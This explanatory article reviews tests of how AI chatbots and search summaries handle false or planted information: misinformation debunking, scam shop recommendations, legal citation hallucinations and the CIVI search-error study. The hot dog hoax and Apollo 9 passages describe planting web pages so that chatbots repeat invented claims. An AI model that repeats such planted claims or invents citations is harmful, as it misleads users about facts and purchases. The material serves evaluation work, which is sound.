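NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it opened with a correct reply or challenged the premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did none of these as complete failures and answers that did only some as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

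A page of links has no conclusion to grade, so a search engine counted as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots failed completely, but less often than the AI summaries failed. Google's summaries still debunked most of the stories they covered, Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

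The standard for search engines is generous, because one good link is enough even if the reader never opens it. That makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, but the comparison is also lenient towards chatbots, because only complete failures count against them. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published nothing of the kind. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI's answer mentioned in its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the supposed number of soldiers. This did not debunk the story, but it was enough to keep the answer from counting as a complete failure. The AI summaries seldom included such late caveats, and they may have failed completely more often partly because they are shorter.

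A model trained before one of these stories appeared had no stored answer for a false page to override, so its failures are more likely due to over-trust than to harmful override. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, which gives some support to this explanation. But some stories may have had few reliable pages about them, which would cause both the bad citations and the bad answers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

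The chatbots' good performance runs against NewsGuard's commercial interest in showing that people need help judging sources. Its earlier audits were less favourable to the chatbots. In 2024 it gave ten chatbots 57 prompts about false stories from one Moscow-based network, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* says they repeated the stories in a third of their responses. By 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that some confused established publications with Russian imitations of them. The questions and scoring changed between the audits and the NPR test, so these figures don't measure how much chatbots have improved.

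### Fake shops

In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon and Le Creuset. Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it gains from alarming results, and it decided which sites were risky. It counted as risky shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over.

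Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site, so the chatbots recommended such a site in roughly 5% of all answers.

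Some of these errors may not have involved a misleading page. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that questions about regional websites and international delivery produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, and that the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that have none. A false page is the more natural explanation for other errors, such as when Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Even then, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model read the shop's own claims, a third party's recommendation or only an address in a list of results, so it doesn't establish that the model trusted a source too much.

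The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the first and second rounds of questions in September. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the tests covered thousands of answers. The companies may have changed their products, or some of the fraudulent sites may have closed.

Fraudsters can also exploit the absence of a genuine page. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that copycat websites appeared after the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent business, and that ChatGPT included them in its shopping results. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found the sites. If the real shop's site is gone, even a model that weighs its sources well may have no genuine site to compare with the copy.

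Product.ai, another company with a stake in the matter, checks product claims for shoppers. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, for example over a price or a specification. Repeating the questions separates stable disagreements from random variation. But a conflict doesn't show which answer was wrong, and two different prices may both be correct at different shops.

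### A hot dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he had invented. Within 24 hours, Gemini, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Claude did not repeat it, possibly because it did not find the page.

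This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens. It identifies the cause of the false answer better than most product tests, because a claim that Germain had just made up could only have come from his page or copies of it. The speed also suggests that the claim came through live search, since training a new model takes much longer than a day.

Germain chose a subject nobody else had written about, so the chatbots had no correct answer or better page to use instead. Still, a page that ranks its own author first should have aroused some suspicion. When Gizmodo later asked the same question, Google's summary named no champion, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to one misleading source. Other people had written about the hoax by then, so the chatbots may have found better pages even if the products had not changed.

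Chinese state television reported a similar case involving an invented wristband called Apollo 9. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), chatbots still recommended it to some users a day after the broadcast, but most have since corrected their answers.

Marketing companies, which sell services to businesses worried about their image in AI answers, have run larger tests. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes 56 questions about a made-up brand, Xarumei. In the first phase, two versions of ChatGPT got 53 or 54 right, while Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. A count of wrong answers would not separate that confusion from errors caused by false pages.

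ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that the agency Fractl gave nine models simulated search results that included a fictional company, and that models recommended it in up to 100% of runs. This laboratory test measures what a model does once the fake company is in its input. In a live product, the rate would also depend on how often the search step finds the company and how highly it ranks it.

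### Citations and legal research

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt, a simpler task than judging a source. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They also made up links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Paid versions were confidently wrong more often than free ones.

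The researchers chose excerpts whose originals appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The answers were on the web, but the tools may not have been able to reach them. Some publishers had blocked the AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but the tools retrieved material from some of these publishers anyway, Columbia Journalism Review found. A wrong web address could come from a blocked page, a poor search or a model that failed to use the right result. Columbia Journalism Review is also part of the news industry, and some of the publishers whose articles were tested were suing AI companies, while others had licensing deals with them.

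A later study at Washington University in St. Louis examined whether cited pages support what Google's AI summaries say. NPR reports that about one factual claim in nine had no support in the cited sources, and that only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabrications. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages and several searches. If so, some of the unsupported claims may have come from pages that the summary didn't cite, but readers have no way to check whether they did.

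*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of legal research tools, put more than 200 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4. The tools' publishers had made strong claims for retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free". The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, fixed their questions in advance so that they could not later select ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or a false claim that a source supported a statement.

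The legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions, which lowered its hallucination rate but didn't make it more useful.

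In a trial before the main test, researchers asked Practical Law's tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. She had joined the majority, but the tool explained her dissent with an argument about imported copyrighted works. It seems to have found a dissent in another case and fitted it to the user's false premise. The British consumer organisation Which? found a similar problem outside law when it put 40 questions to each of six AI tools. Its researchers asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, and ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, although the limit on these tax-free accounts is £20,000 (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*). In both examples the falsehood came from the user, so they are weak evidence about how far the tools trust documents.

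### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Lexis+ AI made a different kind of error in another trial. Asked which standard US courts apply to abortion regulations, it gave the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The same output could have three causes. The search step may have found only older decisions, or found the 2022 decision but ranked it too low to reach the model. Or the model may have read both and followed the older one, which would be evidence neglect. Cymbler and colleagues' tests on French tax law make a search failure plausible, because models there almost always answered correctly when given the right version of the law.

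Product rules may also affect test results. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Bing would now do better on the same test, but that wouldn't show whether its model had become better at judging sources. Google also said that some of its responses had changed. A company can easily fix its answers to published test questions one by one, so a fair retest needs new questions of the same kind.

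Answers also vary even when the product stays the same. In Fractl's experiment, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. A screenshot of one bad answer therefore shows that the error can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does.

The choice of questions also affects every rate. NPR used only stories known to be false, and Google fairly objected that such queries are rare. The error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the test can still compare products on the same questions. The Tow Center's researchers kept only excerpts that Google could find, so their test cannot be used to compare AI tools with Google search.

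### Search traces in CIVI

Researchers can learn more if they build the search tool themselves and record what it returns. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten models, using 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Australia, Canada and the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each question from a government web page, and two people checked it. Each question had eight options, and a model had to select all the correct ones and no others. The models could run up to three rounds of searches and retrieve ten pages. They all used the same search service, so the results describe models with a standard tool, not the consumer products built on them.

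Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 78.3%. Five volunteers who knew the researchers averaged 92.7% on 150 of the questions, with a search engine and unlimited time. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent. The closed-book scores for the GPT and Gemini models are derived from other published figures.

| Model | Correct closed-book | Correct with search available | Questions on which it searched |
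|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 | 78.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.5 | 62.4 | 13.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.0 | 55.3 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.7 | 51.1 | over 99 |

To sort the errors, the researchers first reran each failed question with search switched off and the right government page in the input. If the model still answered wrongly, they called the error a comprehension failure. If it answered correctly, they checked the record of the original attempt. They called the error a search bypass if the model had not searched, a retrieval failure if it had searched but not retrieved the right page, and a grounding failure if it had retrieved the right page but still answered wrongly.

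Averaged over the models, retrieval accounted for 37.6% of the errors and bypass for 34.5%. Comprehension accounted for only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors, which leaves about a quarter as grounding failures. Leung and colleagues examined a pipeline by hand and also attributed about a quarter of its errors to the language model, although they used a different rule.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues contrast the 72.1% with errors caused by gaps in the models' own knowledge. This contrast doesn't work for search bypass, because a model that answers wrongly without searching also lacks the knowledge. More searching might not have corrected those errors either. Gemini 3 Flash did four points worse with search available than without it, although it searched on few questions. Perhaps the extra instructions for using the search tool lowered its accuracy.

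The models behind this average also differed widely. Bypass and retrieval failures made up 92.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, but a model that seldom searches has few chances to misuse what it finds. DeepSeek searched on nearly every question, and these two types made up 48.9% of its errors. Almost all the rest were grounding failures, which occurred on nearly a quarter of the questions it was asked. Getting a model to search more could turn many of its bypass failures into grounding failures.

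These grounding failures come close to the clean test of evidence neglect, because the model could answer correctly when given only the right page but not when it found that page in a search. In some cases, though, the search tool may have passed on only part of the page, or a different page may have misled the model. The retrieval label is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the model found one specific web address. If the model missed that page but read the same facts elsewhere and ignored them, the error would count as a retrieval failure. So would an error caused by following an outdated page or the wrong state's rules, which might be over-trust.

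The researchers also ran all ten models on every question with search switched off. By comparing the answers with and without search, they could count how often search replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. They could then check whether any of the saved pages supported the wrong answer. Users of some commercial chatbots can switch off search and make the first comparison, but only the company has the retrieved pages.
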